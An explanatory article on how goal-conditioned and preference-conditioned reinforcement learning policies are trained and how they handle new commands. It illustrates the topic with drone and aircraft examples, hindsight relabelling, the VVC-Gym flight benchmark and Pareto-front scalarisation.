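# Goal-conditioned and preference-conditioned control policies and how they handle new commands

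## What does it mean for a learned policy to take a command?

A control policy is a rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. On an aircraft, the policy takes in airspeed, attitude and position and outputs settings for the throttle and control surfaces. Reinforcement learning finds such a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, and a neural network stores the result. Many learned policies do a single task. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a target as input, such as a waypoint or a velocity. A preference-conditioned policy instead takes a few numbers that weight competing objectives, such as saving fuel and saving time. Both kinds of input are commands, which the operator can change in flight without changing the network.

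The idea dates back to at least 1993, when Leslie Kaelbling wrote about rewards that depend on a goal. Natarajan and Tadepalli studied learners with changing preferences in 2005. How a policy handles a command its training never covered is a separate question from whether the training worked.

### A policy with one fixed reward

Suppose a small fixed-wing drone has to fly north at 22 metres per second. Its state s is the list of numbers that affect what happens next, such as airspeed, pitch, roll, heading and battery charge. Its action a is one setting of throttle, elevator and ailerons. After each step, the designers' formula gives a reward r, perhaps 1 if the drone is close to the desired velocity and 0 if not. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, in general a probability distribution π(a|s). A transition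 model p(s′|s,a) describes the environment by giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s.

Training tries to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 0.99 and 50 steps per second, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Any γ below 1 keeps the discounted sum finite even in an endless episode, as long as the rewards are bounded.

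The policy π(a|s) takes only the state as input. The target heading and speed, north at 22 metres per second, appear only in the reward formula, which the policy never receives in flight. To make this drone fly east, engineers have to edit the formula and train the policy again.

### Targets and weightings

The remedy for a target g is to put it in both places, so that the policy becomes π(a|s,g) and the reward r(s,a,g). The formulation in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also needs a set of possible goals, a distribution from which training draws them, and a function φ that reads off from any state the goal which that state would satisfy. For a drone commanded in speed, climb angle and heading, φ keeps those three numbers and drops the battery charge. Training then maximises the return averaged over the goals it draws:

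J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ]

A policy can have a high average score across commands and still fail a command that rarely came up. Commands with no chance of coming up don't affect the average.

A target defines what counts as success. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), the policy succeeds if it ends the episode within a distance ε of the goal, and the matching reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. This reward gives an untrained policy almost nothing to learn from, which is one reason for relabelling, the reuse of an episode as training data for a command other than the one it was recorded under. The tolerance is also part of the task. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) accordingly defines a goal as a compact set of numbers paired with a function that measures progress towards what they describe. These numbers describe an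 outcome, which *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) contrasts with an external task label. The difference matters for new commands because 20 metres per second lies physically between 18 and 22, whereas "task 7" lies between "task 6" and "task 8" only in numbering.

*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses weightings of objectives as commands. The reward has one entry per objective, which for a flight might be minus the fuel burned and minus the time taken. The command w is a list of non-negative weights that sum to one, and the policy is π(a|s,w). Training maximises the weighted sum of the returns (linear scalarisation). Every flight that arrives is acceptable, and the weighting picks among those that could not save fuel without taking longer (the Pareto front) rather than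 describing an outcome.

An operator can check from the instruments whether a policy met a target, but can't tell from a single flight whether it followed a weighting. For example, if a trip took 61 minutes and burned 2,400 kg of fuel, the operator would have to compare it with trips under other weightings to tell whether the policy obeyed a weighting of 0.7 on fuel and 0.3 on time. De las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that a policy can ignore its weighting and still do well on the field's usual measures.

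Goals and preference weightings are mathematically similar. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) treats a goal as any parameter of the reward function, which makes a weighting a goal too. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of command fail in different ways.

### The cost index

Airline crews already enter a weighting before most flights. Airbus' *getting to grips with the cost index* (1998) derives it from the cost of a trip, which is the fuel price times the fuel burned, plus the cost of a minute times the minutes flown, plus fixed costs. The fixed costs don't affect the best way to fly. Dividing the rest by the fuel price leaves

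fuel + CI × time

where CI, the cost index, is the cost of time divided by the cost of fuel. In Airbus units it comes out in kilograms per minute. An index of 45, the value in the guide for an A319 or A321 with middling fuel and time costs, means that a minute saved is worth 45 kg of extra fuel.

The crew enters this one number, not a speed, and the flight management computer works out the speeds for climb, cruise and descent. Roberson's *Fuel Conservation Strategies* (2007) gives a typical Boeing 757 cruise speed of Mach 0.778 at an index of zero (minimum fuel), 0.794 at 70, and 0.847 at the maximum of 9999 (minimum time). Airbus insists that the index is meant to optimise trip cost, not to control speed, yet its own survey of airline habits includes several carriers that choose the index because it produces a cruise speed they like. Those carriers are using a weighting to set a target indirectly.

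Dividing by 1 + CI turns the index into weights that sum to one. An index of 45 then puts about 0.02 on fuel and 0.98 on time. The fuel weight is small because of the units, and does not show near-total indifference to fuel. If fuel is counted in lots of 45 kg, the same preference becomes 0.5 and 0.5. The same problem arises in real cockpits. Jeppesen's *Your Aircraft Are Not Flying at Maximum Fuel Efficiency* points out that Boeing divides the hourly cost of time by the cost of 100 pounds of fuel, so an index of 30 on a Boeing and 30 on an Airbus are different commands. (By conversion, the Boeing 30 is about 23 on the Airbus scale.) A weighting has meaning only together with the scales of the objectives, and a policy that learned on one set of scales will respond wrongly to weights that assume another.

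The flight management computer calculates its speeds from a model of the aircraft's performance and is not a learned policy. The cost index is an example of this kind of command, but it is not evidence of how well a neural network would follow one.

### Why one network, and why not a planner

Suppose engineers train the drone on 84 commands: level flight at 18, 22 and 26 metres per second, and climbs of 4° and 8° at the two lower speeds, each on twelve headings 30° apart. They could train a separate network for each command, but most of what each network learned would be the same (how to stay upright, how the throttle affects airspeed), and there would still be no network for 20 metres per second. De las Heras Molins and colleagues give two reasons for using a single conditioned network: training separate networks means repeatedly learning similar behaviour, and it soon takes an impractical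 amount of computation.

The single network can also change its priorities mid-episode. In a game of Tetris, the same researchers switched the weighting halfway through, from an equal split between fast drops and combinations to rotation alone. After a short lag, the policy began to rotate pieces noticeably more often, though this was only one game, judged by eye. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also gives a safety argument for fixed policies in general, which is that verification takes a lot of resources and engineers would probably have to repeat it after every update. This argument is relevant here because a policy that takes commands doesn't need an update for each new job.

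A policy that can take different commands may perform somewhat worse than one trained on a single fixed reward. When de las Heras Molins and colleagues compared their conditioned network with a fixed-reward network, the fixed-reward network scored higher on expected utility in a multiplayer battle game (2.31 against 1.69), about the same in Snake (1.99 against 1.97) and slightly lower in Tetris (5.68 against 5.82). The standard deviations are larger than all three gaps, so these results are weak evidence of a penalty, and they cover only games.

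The older way to handle many commands is to plan anew for each one, and the standard method is model predictive control. As Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the controller measures the state, uses a model of the machine to find the best sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applies only the first input, and solves the problem again at the next step. The target enters the problem as a reference to track, and limits on speed or control deflection enter as explicit constraints.

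Such a planner has no training set, so a new target is just a new number in the same optimisation, with no trained range to fall outside. The planner can still fail if its model is wrong, or if a short horizon leads the machine into a state where no permitted input exists. In the textbook's example, a car brakes too late for an obstacle because the controller didn't look far enough ahead. The optimisation also takes time, but this matters less than it did, since robots now solve these problems tens or hundreds of times a second.

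A learned policy does its heavy computation in training, before the flight. During the flight, it makes one quick pass through a network and outputs an action for any command, even an absurd one. A policy network on its own doesn't check whether a command is feasible, whereas a planner can find that its constraints have no solution.

### Kinds of new command

The same drone can illustrate the ways a command may be new. Suppose also that no training episode contained more than three commands in a row, and that the drone's wing stalls at 14 metres per second.

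| Kind of new command | Example for the drone | What makes it new |
|---|---|---|
| Between trained values (interpolation) | Level at 20 m/s, heading 045° | Speed and heading both fall between trained values |
| Beyond trained values (extrapolation) | Level at 30 m/s, which the airframe can fly | The fastest trained speed was 26 m/s |
| Familiar parts, new combination | A 4° climb at 26 m/s | Training had this angle and this speed, never together |
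| Longer sequence than any trained | A search pattern of twelve legs | Training stopped at three commands in a row |
| Physically unattainable | Level at 10 m/s | The wing cannot hold the drone up |

The first two rows follow common usage, as in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where interpolation means testing inside the range of training values and extrapolation means testing outside it. A single command can involve both. If the command changes from level flight to a 12° climb at 20 metres per second, the speed is an interpolation and the angle is an extrapolation. For the next two rows, Kirk and colleagues borrow terms from research on language. Systematicity means recombining known parts, and productivity means extending to lengths beyond those in training.

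The 4° climb at 26 metres per second deserves some suspicion, even though each number is within its trained limits and would pass a separate check. The trained range is the set of commands from which examples came, and that set contains no fast climbs.

Suppose further that the motor can manage 4° at that speed but not 8°. Both commands are equally new to the policy, but the 8° command is impossible. Whether a command is attainable depends on the machine, while the other rows of the table describe the training set. More training can teach the policy to follow the 4° command. At 8°, it can only change what the drone does instead, which might be to climb less steeply, slow down, or lose control.

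Long sequences of commands are hard partly because a familiar command can arrive when the aircraft is in a state the policy hasn't seen paired with it. In the formal framework of Kirk and colleagues, the task stays fixed within an episode, so changing the command in flight amounts to starting a new episode from wherever the last command left the aircraft. If the drone is still in a steep bank when the next heading arrives, the policy may have trained on that heading but never from that bank. Training has to cover such combinations of state and command, not just the commands.

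Weightings fit the table less well. With two objectives, every possible weighting lies on a line from all weight on fuel to all weight on time, and training can cover the whole line, including its ends. The policy has to extrapolate only if training left out part of the line, for example by drawing fuel weights only from 0.3 to 0.7. No weighting is unattainable, because each has a best available behaviour.

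The usual measure of how well a policy generalises is the generalisation gap, the average return on training tasks minus the average return on test tasks. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to test performance, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

### A new command in a changed environment

A policy may also encounter unfamiliar wind, damage or a different airframe. This is a separate problem from handling a new command, because these changes alter what the drone's actions do, p(s′|s,a), while a new command alters what the drone should achieve. Kirk and colleagues make the same distinction for a driverless car, where the destination sets the reward, the weather affects what the sensors pick up, and the road surface changes how the car responds.

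*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that skill at following new commands does not carry over to coping with new conditions. It studies policies that accept almost any reward function as their command, with no retraining. The method learns how much time each of many behaviours will spend in each state, and uses this to pick a behaviour for a task it has never seen. In a simulated grid of rooms whose doors move between episodes, it found the right action when its data came from one layout. When the data came from several layouts, it averaged over their different futures, so its policy was suboptimal in every layout, including those it had trained on. The paper's remedy is a second network that infers the current conditions from a short stretch of recent movement. In tests that included simulated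 wind, the method with this network achieved up to twice the return of the baselines.

A policy that works in varied conditions also can't be assumed to follow new commands. A drone trained to hold one velocity in a hundred different winds may do that very well, but it hasn't learned to fly at any other velocity.

In flight the two problems can occur together, because which commands are attainable depends on the environment. At 18 metres per second the drone normally flies comfortably above its stall speed. If ice on the wing raises the stall speed to 19, the drone can no longer carry out the 18 metres per second command, even though it is still one of the original 84.

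## How is a policy trained to reach any target it is given?

A goal-conditioned policy is trained to increase its expected return, averaged over the targets drawn during training. If the small drone's 84 commands are drawn equally often, going from never to always achieving one of them adds only 1.2 percentage points to the average success rate. This objective doesn't specify how a policy that can't yet reach any target gets started, and much of the work on training methods addresses that problem.

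### Values that depend on the target

Many reinforcement learning methods rely on a value function, which estimates the return that will follow from a given state. If the reward is 1 on arrival at the target and 0 before, and the discount factor is 0.99, a state 50 steps from the target has a value of about 0.6 and one 200 steps away has a value of about 0.13, so the value measures how near the target is. A related function, Q(s,a), estimates the return after taking action a in state s, and a controller can take the action with the highest Q. In their usual form, both functions assume a single fixed target.

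*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented an algorithm for goals that change while the system runs. In a synthetic environment with random outcomes, it did better than Q-learning, the standard way of estimating Q, and what it learned about one goal helped with others. Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* made the learning more efficient by dividing the state space into a hierarchy, but the resulting paths were slightly worse.

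Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, gave the target to a neural network as an extra input, so that one function V(s,g) covers every pair of state and target. In their preferred design, one network turns the state into a short list of numbers φ(s), another turns the target into a list ψ(g) of the same length, and the value is the dot product of the two lists. To train it, they put known values into a table with a row for each state and a column for each target, and found the lists that best reproduced the table. They then trained the two networks to produce those lists from the raw descriptions of the states and targets. This two-stage method took about a tenth as many training steps as fitting the values directly.

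Because the second network works from a description of the target, it also produces a list for a target it has never seen. Schaul and colleagues tested this in small grid mazes, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal movement scores 100%. After training on a random half of the possible targets, the function was useful on the other half. When training covered targets in only three of four rooms, the score for targets in the fourth room was 24% (±8), which is better than random but much too low for a controller.

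Those tests supplied the correct values in advance. A real learner has to estimate them from experience, and Schaul and colleagues also tried the usual update with the target added:

Q(s,a,g) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,g) + α [ r_g + γ_g max Q(s′,a′,g) ]

Each update moves the estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and α sets how far it moves. The discount γ_g drops to zero at the target, where the task ends. Since each estimate depends on other estimates from the same network, errors can compound, and Schaul and colleagues found that learning tended to become unstable. A more restricted network generalised well once training included about a quarter of the possible pairs of state and target, though it never reached optimal behaviour.

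### Turning a failed turn into a success

The policy learns very little from this update if the reward never changes. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by relabelling. Suppose an aircraft heading due north is commanded to turn 30° right, to within 1°. The reward is −1 for every step outside that tolerance and 0 inside it. The half-trained policy turns too slowly, and when the episode ends after 100 steps the aircraft has turned only 22°. Relabelling then works as follows.

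1. Store each step in a memory as a state, target, action, reward and next state. All 100 entries have the target 30° and the reward −1.
2. Go through the episode again with 22° as the target, and recalculate the rewards. If the last five steps were within 1° of 22°, they now earn 0 and the other 95 still earn −1.
3. Store these 100 new entries alongside the originals.
4. Draw a random batch from the memory, update the networks for Q and for the policy, and fly the next episode.

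The episode is now an example of a successful 22° turn. This is valid because the target affects which actions the policy picks, but not how the aircraft responds to them. The learning algorithm does have to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy wouldn't have taken, because the policy might have banked differently from the start if given a command of 22°.

Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by giving each step several new targets that the same episode reached later, instead of only the final state. For a step when the aircraft has turned 8°, these might be 11°, 15°, 19° and 22°. Four or eight extra targets per step worked best. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the memory still held the original commands.

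A toy problem shows how much difference relabelling can make. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the target is a particular pattern. Without relabelling, a standard algorithm could solve the problem only up to 13 bits, or about 8,000 patterns. With relabelling, it solved the problem with 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ patterns, of which it could have seen only a tiny fraction in training.

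Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box, each time to a commanded position. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none of them without it. On the physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials at first, and in all five after it was retrained with random errors of about 1 cm in the observations. Training on many targets was also faster than training on one, so varied commands can help even if the operator needs only one of them.

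### Two other ways to use the same episode

Supervised learning can use the 22° turn without any reward or value function. Suppose that at step 40 the aircraft had turned 8° and the policy commanded a 15° bank. The training example is then "in this state, with 22° as the target, command a 15° bank". The network learns to make the recorded action as probable as possible, by minimising

L = −E[ log π(a | s, g) ]

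where g is an outcome that the episode reached later. Dibya Ghosh and colleagues turned this into a loop in 2020: collect episodes with the current policy, relabel them with their outcomes, imitate them, and repeat.

This kind of supervised training is simple and avoids the instability that Schaul and colleagues ran into, but it imitates whatever came before an outcome, good or bad. If the aircraft had swung out to 40° and then come back to 22°, the network would learn the detour as a way to turn 22°. If a gust had caused half the turn, the network would learn a bank that is too shallow in still air. More data helps the network learn the average of what happened, which may not be the best way to reach the target. Plain imitation also has trouble joining parts of separate episodes (stitching).

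Contrastive value learning, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues developed in 2022, does estimate values, but gets them from a classification problem. The network receives a state, an action and a possible target, and has to judge whether the target came from later in the same episode or from a random point in the data. If it learns to do this perfectly, its output is

f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g | s,a) / p(g) ]

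Here p(g|s,a) is how likely g is to occur after action a in state s, with later moments counting for less, and p(g) is how common g is in the data. Suppose a right bank makes a heading of 022° three times as likely as average, while level wings make it half as likely. The outputs are log 3 ≈ 1.1 and log 0.5 ≈ −0.7, so the policy should bank. Because p(g) is the same for both actions, it doesn't affect the choice. The method can therefore rank actions without a hand-written reward. But the estimates describe the behaviour that produced the data, so training has to alternate between improving the policy and collecting new episodes.

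### Targets that have to be held

The operator usually wants the aircraft to hold the commanded heading, so passing through it may not be enough to carry out the command. Suppose success now requires ten consecutive steps within 1° of the target. The aircraft in the example turned at about 0.22° per step, so it crossed any 2° band in about nine steps. Relabelling the episode with 22°, or with any other heading it passed through, therefore no longer produces a success, and every copy has a reward of −1 at every step.

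Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Conditioned On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that relabelling helped less in simulated fixed-wing flight as the required hold grew from 10 to 30 steps, until it made no visible difference. With relabelling, a robot arm and a point moving through a maze both succeeded 100% of the time when they only had to arrive at the target. Success fell to 0.7% when the arm first had to pass through a waypoint, and to 4% when the point had to reach its target, leave and come back.

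Their remedy, GCPO, is on-policy, meaning that each update uses only fresh episodes that the current policy flew for the target it was given. This rules out relabelling, so GCPO gets its first successes from demonstrations, which the policy imitates before any trial and error. To produce them, Gong and colleagues ran a conventional feedback controller on a grid of 50,715 target velocities. It reached 10,184 of them, and they kept only those flights.

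The policy then practises by trial and error, following a curriculum. The program periodically tests the policy on random targets and records which ones it reached, with older successes counting for less. It then favours targets that the policy can reach but rarely does. For example, if three regions account for 60%, 30% and 10% of recent successes, weighting each region by the inverse of its share gives them about 11%, 22% and 67% of the new practice. A small penalty for departing from the policy learned by imitation keeps this training from erasing the policy's initial skills.

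Without the demonstrations, GCPO reached 0.04% of its targets. With demonstrations but no curriculum it reached 31%, and with both it reached 46%. On the arm and maze tasks where relabelling had failed, it reached 80% and 48%. The policy must already reach some targets after imitation, because the curriculum is based on past successes.

### A worked case in fixed-wing flight

The flight task in those experiments is now a public test environment. *VVC-Gym* (Gong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated aircraft that has to match a commanded speed, climb angle and azimuth (the compass direction of travel). The policy receives this target along with the aircraft's current roll, pitch and yaw angles, climb angle, azimuth, airspeed, altitude and roll rate. The normal version draws speeds from 150 to 250 metres per second, climb angles within 10° of level and azimuths within 30° of straight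 ahead. The hard version draws speeds from 100 to 300 metres per second, climb angles within 85° of level and azimuths within 170° of straight ahead, which makes the range of targets about 96 times larger by volume.

The environment has two control modes. In end-to-end mode, the policy sets the ailerons, elevator, rudder and engine power directly. In guidance mode, it sets the engine power, a target roll rate and a target load factor (roughly, how hard to pull), and a conventional control law works out the control-surface deflections. On the easier version, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, succeeded 90.4% of the time in guidance mode and 7.6% in end-to-end mode. This difference is larger than any produced by the choice of learning algorithm in the paper. The 90.4% success rate is therefore the combined result of the learned policy and the conventional controller.

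At each step short of the target, the reward is

−(error/σ)ᵇ

where σ scales the error to between 0 and 1, and b sets the shape of the curve. The default b is 0.5, and speed and direction each count for half. An aircraft that is 25 metres per second and 45° off has a scaled error of 0.25 in both, and earns −0.5. Cutting both errors to 0.01 raises the reward to −0.1. With b = 2, the same correction would raise it only from −0.0625 to −0.0001, which leaves little incentive to finish the job.

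Gong and colleagues tried five values of b from 0.25 to 4, and only 0.5 produced a policy that reached targets with any regularity. The larger values gave higher total rewards but almost no successes, so a rising reward curve in training can be misleading. This may help explain why distance-based rewards failed on every robot arm task that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested. They tried powers of 1 and 2, which also failed in VVC-Gym, but none below 1.

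An episode in VVC-Gym can end in seven ways:

| Reason for ending | Default setting |
|---|---|
| Target reached | Velocity within tolerance for 10 steps |
| Timeout | 400 steps |
| Crash | Altitude below the safe minimum, set to 0 |
| Moving away from the target | 20 steps in a row |
| Continuous rolling | 720°, or two full rolls |
| Extreme state | Airspeed of 400 m/s or roll rate of 300° per second |
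| Negative g while steeply banked | Bank above 60° for more than 20 steps |

The last five save computing time by ending flights that have already gone wrong. But every step subtracts a little reward, so a policy could lose less by crashing quickly than by making a long, clumsy attempt. Gong and colleagues prevented this with a penalty equal to the worst possible reward on every remaining step. With their discount factor of 0.995, the penalty is about 156 for a crash at step 100 and about 10 for one at step 390. With a flat penalty of 1,000, policies learned to steer away from the target and wait for the timeout, which carried no penalty, and their success rate stayed near zero.

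The full design did better than a plain version with only the first two endings and a simple distance reward. This held for both SAC plus relabelling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common on-policy algorithm. In a separate test with PPO, success stayed near zero without the endings for bad flights and climbed steadily with them.

Success also depended on how long the policy had to stay within tolerance. It was 84% when a single step was enough, 66% for 10 steps, 45% for 20 and 22% for 30. At ten steps a second, 30 steps is only three seconds.

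### Which method does best?

On the hard version, with a hold of ten steps, Gong and colleagues report these success rates:

| Method | Demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 0.04% |
| SAC | None | 1.1% |
| SAC with relabelling | None | 8.3% |
| Imitation only | First set, about 10,000 flights | 17.1% |
| Imitation, then PPO | First set | 38.3% |
| Imitation, then PPO with a curriculum | First set | 48.6–49.4% |
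| Imitation only | Best set, about 40,000 flights | 42.8% |
| Imitation, then PPO | Best set | 71.7% |

The feedback controller that flew the first set of demonstrations scored 20%, so the policies that went on to train by trial and error far outperformed it. The best set came from repeatedly training a policy and using it to fly better demonstrations. This set covers 79% of the grid of targets, so at least that share is physically attainable. It is unknown how much of the remaining 21% the aircraft could fly, so even a perfect policy might score less than 100%.

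The curriculum seems to matter less than the demonstrations. In the GCPO experiments it added 15 points with the first set but only 6 with the best one, where the final figure was 60%. That is well below the 71.7% in the table, which PPO reached without a curriculum. The GCPO runs used a bare reward of −1 or 0 and had no early endings for bad flights, which could account for the gap, but the two papers also list different learning rates and training lengths. They share authors and some of their figures, so they don't count as independent confirmation. (The 8.3% for relabelling appears in both, and the GCPO paper describes that run as including a curriculum as well.)

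No single method is best on every task. In the maze, when the policy only had to reach the target, relabelling scored 100% and GCPO 93%. On the normal version of the flight task, SAC scored 90% without demonstrations. Imitation followed by on-policy training outperforms the other methods when targets are far apart, flights are long and the aircraft has to hold the target. These comparisons leave out contrastive value learning, so they don't show whether it would do better still.

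All of these methods need a lot of flight time. A typical PPO run lasted 200 million steps, which is about 230 days of flight at ten steps a second. The simulator completes this in roughly 16 hours on one workstation, partly because its flight equations are written in C++, a fast programming language. It leaves out wind and changes in temperature, so Gong and colleagues advise thoroughly checking a policy's robustness before using it on a real aircraft.

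### How training sets the trained range

The trained range depends on relabelling as well as on the list of commands, because relabelling adds targets that nobody commanded. Suppose the small drone, whose fastest command is 26 metres per second, reaches 29 in a dive during an early episode. Relabelling makes 29 a trained target, but only for dives. The training data still has no example of 29 metres per second in level flight, and this gap wouldn't show up in a log of the training speeds.

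Demonstrations narrow the range in a similar way. Gong and colleagues used GCPO to train separate policies, each on demonstrations that all ended at a single azimuth (10°, 90° or 170°). After imitation, the targets each policy could reach clustered around its demonstrated azimuth. They still did after trial and error, even though the curriculum was meant to spread practice more widely. The curriculum works outwards from what the policy can already do, so the starting point still matters. With only the 144 demonstrations at 90°, the final policy reached 3% of the full range of targets. With 1,000 demonstrations spread across the range, it reached 39%, close to the 45% reached with the full set of about 10,000.

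For this reason, Gong and colleagues recommend demonstrations whose targets match, as closely as possible, the ones the policy will have to reach. Better flying in the demonstrations does not make up for poorly matched targets, and may not help at all. When the researchers replaced the controller's flights with much faster ones to the same targets, imitation alone improved slightly, from 17% to 19%, but the policy after GCPO training fell from 46% to 39%. The faster flights were also jerkier, though the researchers could not tell whether that caused the drop.

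## How is a policy trained to follow a weighting such as fuel against time?

A weighting specifies how much of one objective is worth giving up for another, rather than a goal to reach. The training data therefore has to record each objective separately, so the reward and the return are vectors with one entry for fuel and one for time.

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the outcomes that no other available outcome dominates.

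### A flight that no weighting selects

Suppose an aircraft can fly a route in only three ways. The last three columns give fuel + λ × time, where λ is the value of a minute in kilograms of fuel, as in the cost index.

| Flight | Time | Fuel | Cost at λ = 40 | Cost at λ = 50 | Cost at λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 min | 3.0 t | 5,400 kg | 6,000 kg | 6,600 kg |
| B | 70 min | 2.7 t | 5,500 kg | 6,200 kg | 6,900 kg |
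| C | 80 min | 2.0 t | 5,200 kg | 6,000 kg | 6,800 kg |

All three flights are on the Pareto front, because every faster flight burns more fuel. The cost formula is a linear scalarisation. A and C have the same cost when 3,000 + 60λ = 2,000 + 80λ, which gives λ = 50. C has the lowest cost below 50, and A has the lowest cost above it. B has a lower cost than A only if λ is under 30, and a lower cost than C only if λ is over 70, so B is not the lowest-cost flight for any value of λ.

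An operator who raises λ from 49 to 51 therefore gets a flight that is 20 minutes shorter and burns an extra tonne of fuel, and no setting gives a flight in between. This would happen even with a perfectly trained policy, because linear weights can't select outcomes where the front bends inwards. De las Heras Molins and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that linear weights can't enforce a strict ranking of objectives. They still use linear weights because these are simple and easy to interpret.

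Chebyshev scalarisation can select B. It measures how far each outcome falls short of the best available value on each objective, as a fraction of the range, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

max( w_fuel × fuel shortfall, w_time × time shortfall )

The best values here are 60 minutes and 2.0 tonnes, and the ranges are 20 minutes and 1.0 tonne. B falls short of the best fuel value by 0.7 of the range and of the best time by 0.5 of the range. With equal weights, its score is the larger of its weighted shortfalls, max(0.35, 0.25) = 0.35. A and C each score 0.5, so B is the best choice, and it remains so for any fuel weight between about 0.33 and 0.59. Adding the weighted shortfalls instead would give B 0.6, the worst score of the three. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a learning method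 based on weighted Chebyshev scalarisation, but most policies that take a weighting as input use linear scalarisation.

### Averages and single flights

If the airline alternates between A and C, its average flight takes 70 minutes and burns 2.5 tonnes of fuel, 200 kg less than B, although no single flight has those figures. The average is the right measure for an annual fuel bill. But suppose the aircraft has only 2.8 tonnes of usable fuel and has to arrive within 75 minutes. Then A needs too much fuel and C arrives too late, so alternating between them fails every time and only B works.

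Training can apply the operator's utility (a number for how good an outcome is) to the average outcome, which gives the scalarised expected return, or to each flight before averaging, which gives the expected scalarised return. The two are equal with linear weights but can give opposite answers with the Chebyshev formula, where lower scores are better. The average of A and C falls short of the best value on each objective by half the range, so it scores 0.25 and beats B. Scored flight by flight, A and C get 0.5 each and lose to B.

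Training is harder when a nonlinear utility is applied to each flight, because the best action can then depend on the fuel and time already used. With linear weights, the fuel already burned changes every option's score by the same amount, so the policy can ignore it. With the Chebyshev formula, an aircraft that is running late should hurry and one that has burned too much fuel should slow down, even if they are otherwise in the same state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) derives a value update that takes into account the time and the reward accumulated so far.

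Applying a non-linear utility to averages also causes problems. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) tested a form of Q-learning on a task with a minimum requirement for one objective, and the learner's choice of best policy kept changing. Averages also hide how much outcomes vary, so Cai, Zhang and colleagues extend the Pareto front to whole distributions of returns in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They consider this particularly important for autonomous driving.

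If only averages matter, linear weights are less limiting than the three flights suggest. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for problems with finitely many states and actions and no end to the episode, the average returns achievable by policies that may choose actions at random form a convex set. This means that any mixture of two attainable average outcomes is also attainable. B is then no longer on the front, because a mixture of A and C dominates it, and every outcome on the front is optimal for some linear weighting. This is consistent with the warning from de las Heras Molins and colleagues, because the front can bend inward only if the policy has to be deterministic or each flight counts separately. The proof therefore doesn't help an operator with a fuel limit on every flight.

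### One network for every weighting

Training usually uses two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values to guide the actor's updates. Both receive the weighting along with the state. De las Heras Molins and colleagues use a version of PPO that works as follows.

1. Draw a weighting w at random and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Fly the episode with the policy π(a|s,w), recording the reward on each objective.
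3. Train the critic to predict the return on each objective separately.
4. Calculate each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the critic expected, again on each objective. Multiply the advantages by the weights, add them up, and make the action more likely if the total is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose that easing the throttle saves 30 kg of fuel and adds half a minute, compared with the critic's estimate. On the scales used for the three flights, the advantages are +0.03 for fuel and −0.025 for time. With weights of 0.7 on fuel and 0.3 on time, the total is 0.021 − 0.0075 = +0.0135, so the policy learns to ease the throttle more often. With the weights reversed, the total is −0.0085, so it learns to ease the throttle less often. The actor can learn both behaviors only if the weighting is one of its inputs.

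Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a critic works better when it predicts each objective separately than when it predicts only the weighted total. In their test task, Minecart, a cart mines two kinds of ore and burns fuel, and the weights (in effect the prices) change during training. Depending on the weights, the best behaviour may be to favour one ore over the other or, when fuel is too expensive, to stay put. The table gives the average regret, the difference between the best possible weighted return and the one achieved, so lower is better. The weights changed either abruptly, every 50,000 steps, or gradually, over ten episodes.

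| Version | Abrupt changes | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|
| One network without the weighting as input | 0.324 | 0.398 |
| A growing set of separate networks | 0.255 | 0.718 |
| Predicts the total, trained on random past weightings | 0.338 | 0.435 |
| Predicts each objective, trained on random past weightings | 0.288 | 0.278 |
| Predicts each objective, trained on the current weighting only | 0.347 | 0.221 |
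| Predicts each objective, trained on the current weighting and a past one | 0.253 | 0.222 |
| The same, with a more varied memory | 0.180 | 0.219 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in what the network predicts. Separate predictions lowered the regret in both conditions, and much more when the changes were gradual. The fifth row shows forgetting, in which a network trained on only one weighting for a long time loses what it learned for the others. Abels and colleagues therefore train on each stored step twice, once with the current weighting and once with a random earlier one.

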